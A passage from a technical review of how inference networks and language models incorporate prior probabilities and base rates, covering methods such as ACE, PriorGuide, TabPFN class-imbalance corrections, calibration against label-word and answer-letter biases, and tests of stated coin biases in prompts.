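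Retraining on coins drawn from Beta(20,20) would help only this user. If the network outputs the whole posterior curve, the user can multiply it by the ratio of the new prior to the old one at every point and rescale the result. This is easy with one unknown, but the number of points grows very quickly as unknowns are added. Many networks of this kind also output random samples from the posterior instead of a curve.

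### Stating the prior as a histogram

*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), a network that takes the prior as an input along with the data. ACE is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and it processes each item in a set using information from the others.

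The user gives ACE a histogram for each unknown, with 100 bins of equal width covering its possible range. A small network converts the 100 bin probabilities into a vector, and ACE adds a second vector that identifies the unknown. The transformer receives the sum as an input item, along with the data points. If the user knows the exact value of an unknown, they can provide that value instead of a histogram.

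For each training problem, a program generates a prior for every unknown. The prior is flat one time in five, and otherwise consists of one or more bell curves with random centres, widths and weights. The program draws each unknown's true value from its prior, simulates data from the true values, and gives the network both the priors and the data. The network outputs a probability distribution for each unknown, and the loss penalises it for giving the true value a low probability. For a continuous unknown, the output is a weighted mixture of bell curves, usually 20 of them. For a discrete unknown, it is a probability for each possible value.

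This procedure teaches the network Bayes' rule by example. If the problems were about coins, many would include 7 heads in 10 flips. Among those problems, the true probability of heads would average 0.667 when the histogram was flat and 0.54 when it resembled Beta(20,20). A network that ignored the histogram would do badly on both groups, and one that gave it half its proper weight would still lose accuracy. The loss is lowest only when the network outputs the exact posterior for each prior, which a real network only approximates.

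Chang and colleagues tested ACE on inferring the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve from samples, a problem whose exact posterior can be computed. Over 100 examples with random priors, ACE's posteriors closely matched the exact ones in centre and width.

The researchers also tested ACE on three scientific simulators. With no stated prior, its typical error for the parameters of a fluctuating time series was 0.48. A prior with a standard deviation of 25% of each parameter's range reduced this to 0.43, and one with 10% reduced it to 0.27. For a model of radio signals, the errors were 0.24, 0.21 and 0.13. For an epidemic model, the error was 0.02 in all three cases, presumably because the data already determined the parameters. The researchers centred the priors near the true values, so any network that used them even partly would have improved.

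A calibration test on the radio model gives better evidence that the weight is right. If the true values come from the stated prior, they should fall evenly across a correct method's posteriors, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth, and so on. Over 100 random priors, the average deviation from this pattern was 0.03 when ACE received the prior and 0.10 when it did not. A network that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass this test, but ACE's low errors rule that out.

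ACE can also treat an image's class as an unknown. Chang and colleagues used it to recognise handwritten digits from a fraction of their pixels, but they did not give it a class prior in that experiment, so its accuracy with one is unknown.

### Priors that ACE cannot express

ACE takes a separate histogram for each unknown, so its prior treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose an epidemiologist believes that a disease either spreads fast and clears fast, or spreads slowly and clears slowly, with equal probability. The histograms for spread and clearance each have two equal peaks, and together they describe four equally likely combinations. Half of the prior probability therefore goes to the two combinations the epidemiologist ruled out. Chang and colleagues also restrict the method to a small number of unknowns and to smooth priors.

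Other networks represent priors differently but must also be trained on them. Distribution Transformers, for example, take the prior as a mixture of bell curves, and another method lets the user pick from a limited set of priors fixed before training. In each case the developers have to guess during training what kinds of priors users will want.

A stated prior can also be wrong. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues used ACE to search for the lowest point of a function, given a prior on its location. They mixed 10% of a flat prior into the stated one so that the search could leave the favoured region if the lowest point was elsewhere. Giving an unlisted species a small probability instead of zero protects the user in the same way.

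### Changing the prior after training

*PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) avoids training on a range of priors. It starts with a diffusion model that has learned the posterior under a single broad prior. The model samples plausible parameter values for the data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.

The new posterior is proportional to the old one times the ratio of the new prior to the old prior, just as for a classifier. The simplest way to apply this is to generate samples from the old posterior and keep each one with a probability proportional to its ratio. This works but discards most of the samples. On the radio model, with a narrow new prior, Yang and colleagues kept only 0.63% of them.

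PriorGuide applies the ratio during sampling. At each step, the diffusion model computes a direction that makes the noisy values more plausible under the old posterior. PriorGuide adds a second direction, towards values where the ratio is high. Because the current values are still noisy, PriorGuide uses the average ratio over the clean values they might become.

That average has no exact formula, so the method approximates the possible clean values as a bell curve and the ratio as a sum of bell curves, which gives the average a closed formula. If the training prior was uniform, the ratio is proportional to the new prior. Otherwise the method has to fit the sum to the ratio numerically for every new prior, and Yang and colleagues used a million optimisation steps for this.

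The first approximation becomes exact as the noise disappears, so PriorGuide can improve its samples by adding correction steps at each noise level. Each step is a small random move guided by the same two directions. Unlike ACE, PriorGuide can use priors that link several unknowns.

Yang and colleagues compared it with ACE and with the unmodified diffusion model, which ignores the new prior. Four of them had also worked on ACE, so they had little reason to put ACE at a disadvantage. The new priors in the table below were bell curves one-fifth as wide as the training prior and independent across unknowns, so ACE could represent them. The numbers measure how far each method's distribution for a single unknown is from a reference posterior, averaged over the unknowns, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

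| Problem | Unknowns | New prior ignored | ACE | PriorGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moons (a standard test problem) | 2 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Fluctuating time series | 2 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Radio signals | 4 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Human perception | 5 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Bell-curve means | 10 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Bell-curve means | 20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Using ACE always gave better results than ignoring the prior, though only slightly better on the radio model. PriorGuide was the most accurate on all six problems, but with priors half as wide as the training prior, its error on the perception model was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for ACE and 0.35 for ignoring the prior.

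The gap was largest for a prior unlike anything in ACE's training. On Two Moons, Yang and colleagues used the posterior from one observation, a pair of separate crescents, as the prior for a second observation. PriorGuide's error was 0.22, while ACE's was 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.66 from ignoring the prior. They attribute ACE's poor result to the prior's unfamiliar shape. Some of the error probably also arises because separate histograms cannot describe a pair of crescents.

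PriorGuide's flexibility requires extra computation each time someone uses it. Most of the tests used 25 noise-removal steps with eight corrections each, or 225 runs of the network, and 1,000 samples took about 150 seconds. ACE needs one run, and produced 1,000 samples for each of 100 data sets in 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, though on a simpler problem. On the radio model, PriorGuide was about as accurate as discarding samples, but discarding needs roughly eight times as much computation when only 0.63% of samples survive.

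The new prior also has to lie within the region covered by the training prior. If a network trained only on coins with a 40% to 60% chance of heads, its training included no flips of a 90% coin, and a ratio can't make up for the missing data. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using broad training priors and checking that almost none of the new prior falls outside them. They consider the method most useful for problems with about 5 to 20 unknowns and a simulator that takes too much computation to run again.

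### Describing the likelihood as well

ACE and PriorGuide accept a new prior but still depend on the simulator used in training, which fixes the likelihood, meaning how the unknowns produce the data. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, let the user change both the prior and the likelihood. An Amortized Factor Inference Network (AFIN) receives a list with one entry for the prior and one for each observation. Each entry has a type label and some numbers. For example, the prior could be "Gaussian" with a mean and a standard deviation, and an observation could be "binomial" with a count of successes. Ko and Domke's trained network supports three types of prior and four types of likelihood.

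A user could describe the coin to the network using the log odds of heads. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.32 is close to Beta(20,20) on that scale, and the ten flips are a single binomial observation.

The design imitates the cases where Bayes' rule reduces to addition. For example, a Beta(20,20) prior counts as 20 heads and 20 tails, and adding 7 observed heads and 3 observed tails gives a Beta(27,23) posterior. An AFIN likewise converts each entry into a set of numbers, adds up the sets and converts the total into a posterior, but it learns both conversions. Most problems don't reduce to addition this way, because the best summary of one entry depends on the others. The network therefore lets the entries exchange information before it adds them. When Ko and Domke removed this exchange, the error in the posterior mean rose from 0.053 to 0.290, although the reduced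 network was also smaller.

Training took less than a day on one graphics processor, and a prediction takes about 15 milliseconds. The network always outputs a single bell curve, possibly in many dimensions, so it cannot represent a posterior with two peaks. Users can correct the output by drawing samples from it and weighting each sample by its exact prior times its exact likelihood, divided by the probability density the network gave it. This corrects mistakes in the network's use of the prior if the samples cover the region where the exact posterior is concentrated. With up to 500 million samples, the corrected network came closer to the reference posteriors than every competing method on 12 real data sets, taking about 2 to 10 seconds per data set.

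The stated prior matters most when data are scarce, but the results are less favourable there. On problems with 16 unknowns and a single observation, a standard sampling algorithm was more accurate than the corrected network if it had enough time. Performance also worsens outside the training range, which stopped at 256 observations. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 87.5% of the time on problems like those in training, but only 57% of the time in a test with up to 1,024 observations. To add a new type of likelihood, Ko and Domke trained a small additional component for about five hours. New types of prior presumably need similar training, so users can still choose only from types that someone has prepared.

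### Class frequencies in a table of examples

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) apply amortized inference to classification. The best known is TabPFN, which works on tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient. The user gives it labelled rows and one unlabelled row, and it predicts the missing label without updating its weights. Developers train it on millions of synthetic tables, each generated from random cause-and-effect relationships among the columns.

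The "prior" in the name refers to this distribution over ways of generating tables. It determines, for instance, whether the network favours simple or complicated relationships, and it is fixed in the weights like the coin network's uniform prior. A well-trained PFN should instead take its class prior from the label frequencies in the labelled rows. The rows and the queries come from the same source during training, so the share of each label among the rows is good evidence of how common that class is among the queries. Changing the label frequencies in the rows therefore changes the class prior without retraining.

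McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested a recent version, TabPFN-2.5, on 11 data sets with two classes. The rarer class made up between 5% and 30% of the labelled rows but always half of the queries. They compared the uncorrected network with four remedies:

| Method | Average accuracy over both classes | Accuracy on the worse class |
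|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Decision threshold lowered to the rare class's share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Common-class rows removed until the classes are equal | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Rare-class rows repeated until the classes are equal | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic rare-class rows added | 69.1% | 40.7% |

Of the remedies, lowering the threshold gives the best average accuracy. It is a familiar correction that replaces one prior with another, in this case the uneven prior of the rows with the equal prior of the queries.

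McDowell and colleagues describe the uncorrected network as biased towards the common class. It was well calibrated when the rows were balanced, but it increasingly underestimated the rare class as they became less balanced. However, a network that used its prior perfectly would show the same pattern in this test. Suppose a query's features point equally to both classes and the rare class makes up 10% of the rows. In a population like the rows, the correct probability for the rare class is 10%, but half of such queries in the test belong to it because the test is balanced. The apparent bias then comes from label shift that the researchers created, and nothing in the network's input indicated that shift.

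Two of their results support this reading. On a data set of chess endgames, the threshold with the best average accuracy stayed close to the rare class's share as they varied that share from 5% to 50%, as Bayes' rule predicts for a prior weight of 1. On a financial data set whose columns carry almost no information about the label, the uncorrected network correctly identified only 0.1% of one class. If the evidence is worthless, always choosing the more common class is the correct response to an uneven prior. Lowering the threshold on the financial data raised average accuracy only from 50.0% to 50.4%.

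Having few examples of a class causes a separate problem, which changing the prior cannot fix. When only a tenth of 25 rows belonged to the rare class, the network separated the two classes much less well than when the rows were balanced, because two or three examples are too few to show much about what a class looks like.

The results suggest that when the base rate is known, it is usually better to keep all the rows and correct the network's output than to convey the base rate by repeating or removing rows. Repeating rows changes the label frequencies as intended, but it gave worse results than making no adjustment. McDowell and colleagues explain that the network fits the repeated rows too closely. Removing rows works and saves computation, but it discards evidence.

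As with any classifier, that correction is exact only under label shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out that these networks can lose accuracy without warning when the queries differ from the labelled rows in other ways. To prepare for such differences, one variant of TabPFN trains on synthetic tables whose causes and effects change over time. Nguyen and colleagues found that this variant did not close the accuracy gap across 14 data sets, and that it made predictions measurably worse on three of them.

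### What a prior in words would require

All of these networks need a formally specified prior, given as a histogram, a mathematical function, a type label with numbers or a set of labelled rows. The method that comes closest to using language is Masked Language Inference (Wu and Goodman, 2022), which Ko and Domke include in their comparison. It takes as input the text of probabilistic programs, which is code that specifies exactly how to draw the unknowns and the data. Even with such precise text, it matches the accuracy of standard sampling only after extra fitting for each task.

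ACE's training procedure could in principle use sentences instead of histograms. The procedure works because the true values in the simulated problems are drawn from the stated priors, so developers would have to pair each sentence with base rates that match what people mean by it. That would require data on how people use words like "rare". The same word can also imply very different frequencies in different contexts. For example, a rare side effect is much less common than a rare day off.

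A vague sentence can still be used correctly as a prior. Suppose people say "most patients here are healthy" equally often in clinics where 60%, 80% and 95% of patients are healthy. For a single patient, the best prior is the average, about 78%. If the network is given several patients from the same clinic, their results should gradually show which kind of clinic it is. A network trained on such groups could learn to update the percentage it takes "most" to mean, as well as its diagnoses. A language model, which can already process written sentences, could be fine-tuned on problems like these using the same procedure.

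The network could produce the same wrong answer by extracting the wrong prior from the sentence or by giving the prior the wrong weight. An experimenter could separate these errors by first giving the network the sentence with no information about the patient. Its answer would be the prior it had extracted. Comparing that answer with its answers for patients with known test results would show how much weight the network gives the prior.

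## The label preferences a language model already has

A language model would answer a question about an unknown patient even if nobody had told it how common the disease is. It might give "healthy" a probability of 70% because the word is common in its training text, or because it came first in a list of options. This label preference acts as an unstated prior, and any prior the user states is added to it.

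### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To use it as a classifier, a developer chooses a label word for each class, such as "amazing" and "bad" for film reviews, and writes a prompt that contains the review and asks for its sentiment. The probability of a class is the probability that its label word comes next, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the label words.

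*Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a model classifying the review "Inception was great!". The model gives "amazing" a probability of 2% and "bad" 3%, so the classifier calls the review negative. The paper's figures imply that without a review, "amazing" would have a probability of only 0.25% and "bad" 5%. The review therefore made "amazing" 8 times as probable and "bad" only 0.6 times as probable. This is evidence of about 13 to 1 for a positive review, but the model's existing preference for "bad" outweighs it.

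### Where the preferences come from

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied these preferences in GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. On encyclopaedia articles with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topic words that are frequent on the web, with a correlation of 0.67 between a word's frequency and how often GPT-3 chose it.

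The examples in the prompt also affected the predictions. The smallest GPT-3 model tested favoured whichever sentiment had more examples, but it also favoured the sentiment of the last examples. When a negative review followed three positive ones, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy from 54% to 93%.

Favouring the more frequent label can be reasonable, as it was for TabPFN, but it lowered accuracy here because the test reviews were balanced. An effect of example order is harder to justify, because the order usually contains no information about base rates.

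Word frequency explains less than these early results suggest. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares pairs of label words in language models that generate text by removing noise. In 14 cases where the models drifted towards one label and one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, they drifted towards the more common word only seven times. The preference measured without any examples was a better predictor, giving the correct direction in 33 of 45 cases. Users therefore have to measure a model's preference rather than infer it from word counts.

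Models can favour a particular letter when answering multiple-choice questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A when option A was "heat", and still answered A when rotating the options put "electrical", "solar" or "light" there. "Heat" kept between 32% and 44% of the probability in those rotated orderings, so the evidence had some effect, but the preference for A outweighed it.

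### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

Zhao and colleagues measure the preference by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 assigned a probability of 61.8% to the positive label for "N/A". To correct for the preference, they divide each class's probability for a real input by its probability for the content-free input, then rescale the results to sum to 1. In practice, they average the probabilities from three content-free inputs. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

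The same calculation has room for a stated prior. Suppose that a model says "positive" with a probability of 70% on an empty input and 80% on a real review, and the user knows that only 10% of the reviews are positive:

| Step | Odds of "positive" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output for the review | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Divide by the odds for the empty input, 7 to 3 | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| Multiply by the stated prior odds, 1 to 9 | 12 to 63 | 16% |

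This is logit adjustment with the empty-input answer in place of the training prior. Skipping the second step and applying the 10% prior directly to the output would give odds of 4 to 9, or 31%, nearly twice the correct figure.

The correction can also remove a stated prior. If the prompt states that 10% of reviews are positive, a model that used this information perfectly would give "positive" a probability of 10% on an empty input. Dividing by the model's probabilities for that input would restore even odds. The empty-input prompt should therefore leave out the stated prior, and the user should apply it afterwards.

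An empty input may also be a poor substitute for a real one. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested this correction on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The correction helped on most yes-or-no questions, but on four-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, it lowered the base version's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and made its answers less evenly spread over the letters. The version trained to follow instructions lost less than two points.

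### Matching the average prediction

Another way to measure the preference is to use a collection of real, unlabelled inputs. Liusie and colleagues multiply each class's probability by a weight and search for the weights that make the average prediction over the collection match a chosen distribution, in their case equal class frequencies.

The tests used Flan-T5 large, a model from Google, with six prompts per task. Tasks with two classes had 25 pairs of label words, and tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another had 64 sets of three. The tests were repeated on Llama-2-chat 7B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the accuracy with the best possible weights, which were found using the true labels.

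| Model and task | Uncorrected | Empty input | Matched average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, film reviews (IMDb) | 85.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| Flan-T5, entailment (SNLI) | 45.2 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Flan-T5, paraphrases (QQP) | 65.4 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama-2, film reviews (IMDb) | 85.8 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama-2, entailment (SNLI) | 35.1 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
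| Llama-2, paraphrases (QQP) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 66.8 |

Matching did better than the empty input in every row. For Flan-T5 it came close to the best weights, which suggests that most of the damage from a badly chosen label word was a constant shift. Llama-2 still did poorly on entailment after matching, and even the best weights gave only 43% with three classes. The large gap on paraphrases is probably because most pairs in that collection are not paraphrases, so equal frequencies are the wrong target.

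Adjusting a model's average prediction to the wrong target can do harm even when the model has no label preference. Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews are positive and a model classifies all 100 correctly with near certainty. Its average prediction is about 80% positive, and adjusting that average to 50% would push about 30 positive reviews into the negative class. An average over new inputs depends on both the model's preference and the true class frequencies, so we can't tell from the average alone how much each contributes.

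One solution is to correct the model's predictions using the known class frequencies. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, 2023) calls this Semi-Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation (SUCPA). The simple version averages the model's predictions on unlabelled texts from the task. It then replaces the prior as for a trained classifier, with this average as the old prior and the known class frequencies as the new one.

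A second version repeats the estimate until the average of the corrected predictions equals the known frequencies. This is Liusie and colleagues' matching with an uneven target. In the example of the 100 reviews, the target would be 80%, and SUCPA would correctly leave the predictions unchanged.

Estienne tested both versions on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found little difference between them. TREC, a collection of questions, was the most uneven of the four data sets, with 28% of its questions asking for a description and 2% for an abbreviation. On TREC, SUCPA made fewer errors than the same method with equal frequencies, provided it had enough texts. On the encyclopaedia articles, it did worse than no correction when it had fewer than 80 texts. Estienne had counted the class frequencies from those same few texts, and a user who already knew the frequencies would not have this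 problem.

Ordinary calibration with labelled texts, which can also correct overconfidence, did better still, especially on the quality of the probabilities.

Bhatt and Ivanova separate preference from frequency by averaging the log probabilities over 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers from each class, so an uneven average must come from the model. On yes-or-no reading questions, subtracting this average raised the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 59% to 88%. But the amounts to subtract rarely carried over. Only 10% of transfers between models in the same family or between prompt formats kept at least 80% of the benefit, compared with 22% of transfers between data sets. Anyone who rewords a prompt should therefore measure the preference again.

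### Supplying a label distribution to an image model

CLIP, an OpenAI model, classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the most similar. It needs no labelled examples of the classes, which makes it a zero-shot model. Kahana, Cohen and Hoshen (2022), in *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors*, point out that CLIP's similarity scores relate only indirectly to probabilities, and that users may have no labelled training data to correct them with.

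The CLIPPR method trains a small network on top of CLIP's fixed image encoder. The loss penalises the network both for departing from CLIP's original labels and for predicting a different distribution of labels from the one the user supplied.

They tested it on more than 20,000 photographs of faces, using a bell curve as the supplied distribution of ages. The average error fell from 7.99 years to 5.73, compared with 4.21 for a network trained on the true ages. On ImageNet, with equal frequencies as the prior, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.4%. The supplied distribution also helped them choose among six wordings of the prompt. Before any training, the wording whose predicted ages best matched the distribution had an error of 7.96 years, while the one whose predictions matched it least had an error of 14.37 years.

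The mean and width of the bell curve came from the data set, so the user's knowledge was unusually good. Moving the mean from 33 to 40 years raised the error to 7.14, and moving it to 45 raised the error to 9.25, which is worse than CLIP alone.

Matching a distribution also differs from applying Bayes' rule to each image. When Kahana and colleagues tried to predict the production year of mobile phones, CLIP did no better than chance, and CLIPPR could only assign years at random in the supplied proportions. With uninformative evidence, Bayes' rule would give every phone the same posterior, equal to the prior. *OTTER* (2024) also works on whole collections. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions, to fit a zero-shot model's predictions to specified class shares.

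### Answer letters and written reasoning

If a letter preference were the same for every question, dividing it out would remove it completely. Ok and colleagues tested this correction on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, estimating each model's letter preference from 5% of the questions. On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct answer, and by 9.6 points after the correction. But about as many answers as before changed when the options were reordered, and accuracy rose by only half a point. A single number per letter therefore describes the preference only roughly.

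Letting the model reason first does not reliably help either. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, measured letter preferences in Llama 3.1 8B with a blank question whose four options were the identical word "choice". They then gave it MMLU questions, asked of each option whether it was the most correct, and picked the one with the highest probability of "Yes". They compared three methods:

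| Method | Variation in chosen letters that the blank question explains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68% | 38% |
| Up to 100 tokens of reasoning first | 93% | 36% |
| Separate reasoning about each option (APriCoT) | 35% | 43% |

With ordinary reasoning, the model chose C almost every time and never chose D. Moore and colleagues suggest that it chose an answer early and then generated reasoning to support it. APriCoT prevents this by making the model evaluate each option in turn, ten times per option. With APriCoT, the model's answers were spread over the letters almost as evenly as the correct answers.

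However, the letters with the highest probabilities on the blank question were the ones the model chose least often on real questions, and Moore and colleagues have no explanation for this. Dividing by the blank-question probabilities would therefore have made the imbalance worse. The accuracies they report are also low for this model. Bhatt and Ivanova got between 52% and 73% from Llama 3.1 8B on groups of MMLU subjects by comparing the letters' probabilities directly, so the yes-or-no format may have caused some of the problem that APriCoT corrected.

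### When a learned prior overrides certain evidence

A prior should influence the answer when the evidence is uncertain. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where it should have no influence. One task asked Llama 3 8B to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel".

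Only "infidel" could have produced that code, so no prior over words should change the answer. The mistake means that the model gave the evidence too little weight relative to the learned probability of the word sequence. It made similar mistakes with acronyms and when counting repeated letters, where it tended to answer with multiples of ten. Image models make a comparable error when they answer from expectation rather than from the image.

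Zhang and colleagues looked for this prior inside the network. They asked the model to guess an answer before it received the coded text, which gave a ranking of words by prior probability. They converted the internal state at each of the 32 layers into word scores and compared the resulting rankings with the prior ranking. Most layers matched the prior on nearly all questions or on almost none, which suggested that an intervention at the right place might remove the prior.

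Two simple interventions failed. Pushing the internal state in a direction that earlier research had linked to relying on the prompt over learned knowledge left accuracy at 9.5% for counting and 3.9% for acronyms, below the unmodified model. Blocking the direction associated with word frequency gave 19.8% and 6.7%. An added instruction and a small amount of further training worked better:

| | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
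|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Instruction not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have memorised them. Fine-tuning may still have taught it the tasks, but two results count against this. The gains were smaller on multiplication and on writing a given number of letters, where all the possible answers are rare strings and a learned prior would give little preference to any of them. The peaks at multiples of ten also disappeared from the counting results. The instruction's success on two tasks is harder to attribute to teaching, because the instruction contained no information about how to count or form acronyms.

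### Letter preferences in 2026 models

The largest current models show much weaker letter preferences on knowledge questions. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) 535 MMLU questions with the options in four orders. They detected no letter preference in any of the three, though their test was conservative and could have missed small ones. Reordering the options changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, while repeating the question changed 1.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers more often after a reordering (21%) than after a repetition (17%).

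*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which every correct MMLU answer was placed at the same letter, with the test repeated for each letter. Without examples or reasoning, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points. When the models were asked to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V4's gap fell to 1.5 points, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 in English and was 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less preference in its reasoning mode, in which it writes many intermediate steps before answering.

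Reasoning had the opposite effect in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested four small open models on choices that were matters of taste, such as how much risk to accept. With reasoning, the estimated preference for a position grew in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. The difference may be that reasoning about a factual question can lead to a correct answer that overrides the model's preference for a letter, while a question of taste has no correct answer.

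Small preferences also remain in some larger models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave a Claude model questions about international crises, each with five options in random order. The model chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected if it had no preference for any position.

All these tests concern letters and positions. Shuffling the options reveals a preference for A, but not a preference for "malignant" over "benign", because that preference follows the word to its new position. To detect a preference for a word, an experimenter needs an empty input or cases with known classes, and there is much less evidence on word preferences in current frontier models.

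### When a service hides token probabilities

Dividing by the probabilities for an empty input, matching averages, SUCPA and Bhatt and Ivanova's correction all need the probability of each label word. APriCoT needs the probability of "Yes", and CLIPPR needs the output of the image encoder. None of these methods works as designed if a service returns only the text of an answer.

Reordering the options still works. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers asked each question with the options in three different orders and used the majority answer, or the original answer if all three differed. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the gain came from only two changed answers. A vote can also settle on a wrong answer, and it can't be combined with a stated prior because it produces a label, such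 as "positive", without odds to multiply.

A user could estimate the odds by asking the same question many times. If 80 of 100 replies are "positive", the estimate of 80% has a standard error of four points, which is often good enough. If all 100 are "positive", the odds could be 50 to 1 or 5,000 to 1, and with a stated prior of 10% these would give posteriors of 85% and 99.8%. The share of replies may also not be a posterior, since a model that assigns "positive" a probability of 80% could reasonably give that answer every time. The other options are to ask the model to state a probability in words, or to write the base rate into the prompt and rely on the model to combine it with the evidence.

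## Numerical base rates written into a prompt

Writing the base rate into the prompt saves the user the arithmetic, provided the model does it correctly. Researchers can check this with problems that state every number needed for Bayes' rule, because they can then calculate the exact posterior themselves. Recent models that write out intermediate steps solve such problems almost perfectly. Models that have to answer in a single step often fail, and base-rate neglect is not always the cause. A stated base rate barely affects some models' answers and affects others' several times too strongly.

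### Coins with a stated bias

The simplest test gives a model a prior and no evidence. If a prompt states that a coin lands on heads 20% of the time, the next flip has a 20% chance of heads. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models such statements, followed by an unfinished sentence about a flip, and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. They tested Gemma 2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5 mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE, all from 2023 or 2024. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions.

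When the prompt stated no bias, every model favoured heads. Stating a bias hardly changed the base models' predictions, which generally stayed at about 60% to 80% heads. A model has a prior weight of zero if it gives heads a probability of 70% whether the stated figure is 20% or 80%. The instruct models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%, but they still leaned towards heads. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

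The task itself may explain part of this. A base model predicts how a text continues, and people may write "heads" more often than "tails" even after describing an unfair coin.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that examples had a much stronger effect than explicit statements. Listing the results of three earlier flips in the prompt clearly improved the predictions, although even 100 flips did not bring them fully into line with the coin's bias. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who accepts the stated bias as fact would ignore the earlier flips, because if the coin certainly lands on heads 20% of the time, they contain no further information about the next one.

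Gupta and colleagues also argue that the models' errors come mainly from wrong priors and not from wrong updates. To test this, they showed the models 100 flips of a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the last 50. They compared the models' changing predictions with a Bayesian calculation that counts heads and tails, starting from a prior that works like a few imaginary flips. The calculation includes a forgetting factor, γ, which multiplies the earlier counts before each new flip is added. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias sets γ to 1.

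This calculation followed the models' predictions closely in some cases, but often only with a low γ:

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Weight of the latest flip after many flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.69 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE, base | 0.33 | 67% |

The last column equals 1 − γ. With a γ of 0.47, the starting prior keeps about 2% of its weight after five flips, so it cannot be the main source of error for long. Some discounting of older flips makes sense when a coin's bias changes, but giving half of the weight to the latest flip discounts them far too fast for this coin. The results therefore support the claim about starting priors better for Llama's base model than for its instruct version.

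### Changing only the base rate

Most experiments measure only how far a model's answer is from the correct posterior. This distance doesn't show whether the model misweighted the prior, the evidence, or both, because different combinations of the two weights can produce the same wrong answer, as in the mammogram problem.

An experimenter can isolate the prior weight by asking the same question twice and changing only the base rate. In the regression from the first section, the lean towards one answer and the evidence term are the same both times, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one log posterior odds from the other. The difference is the prior weight times the change in the log prior odds. This works even if nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio.

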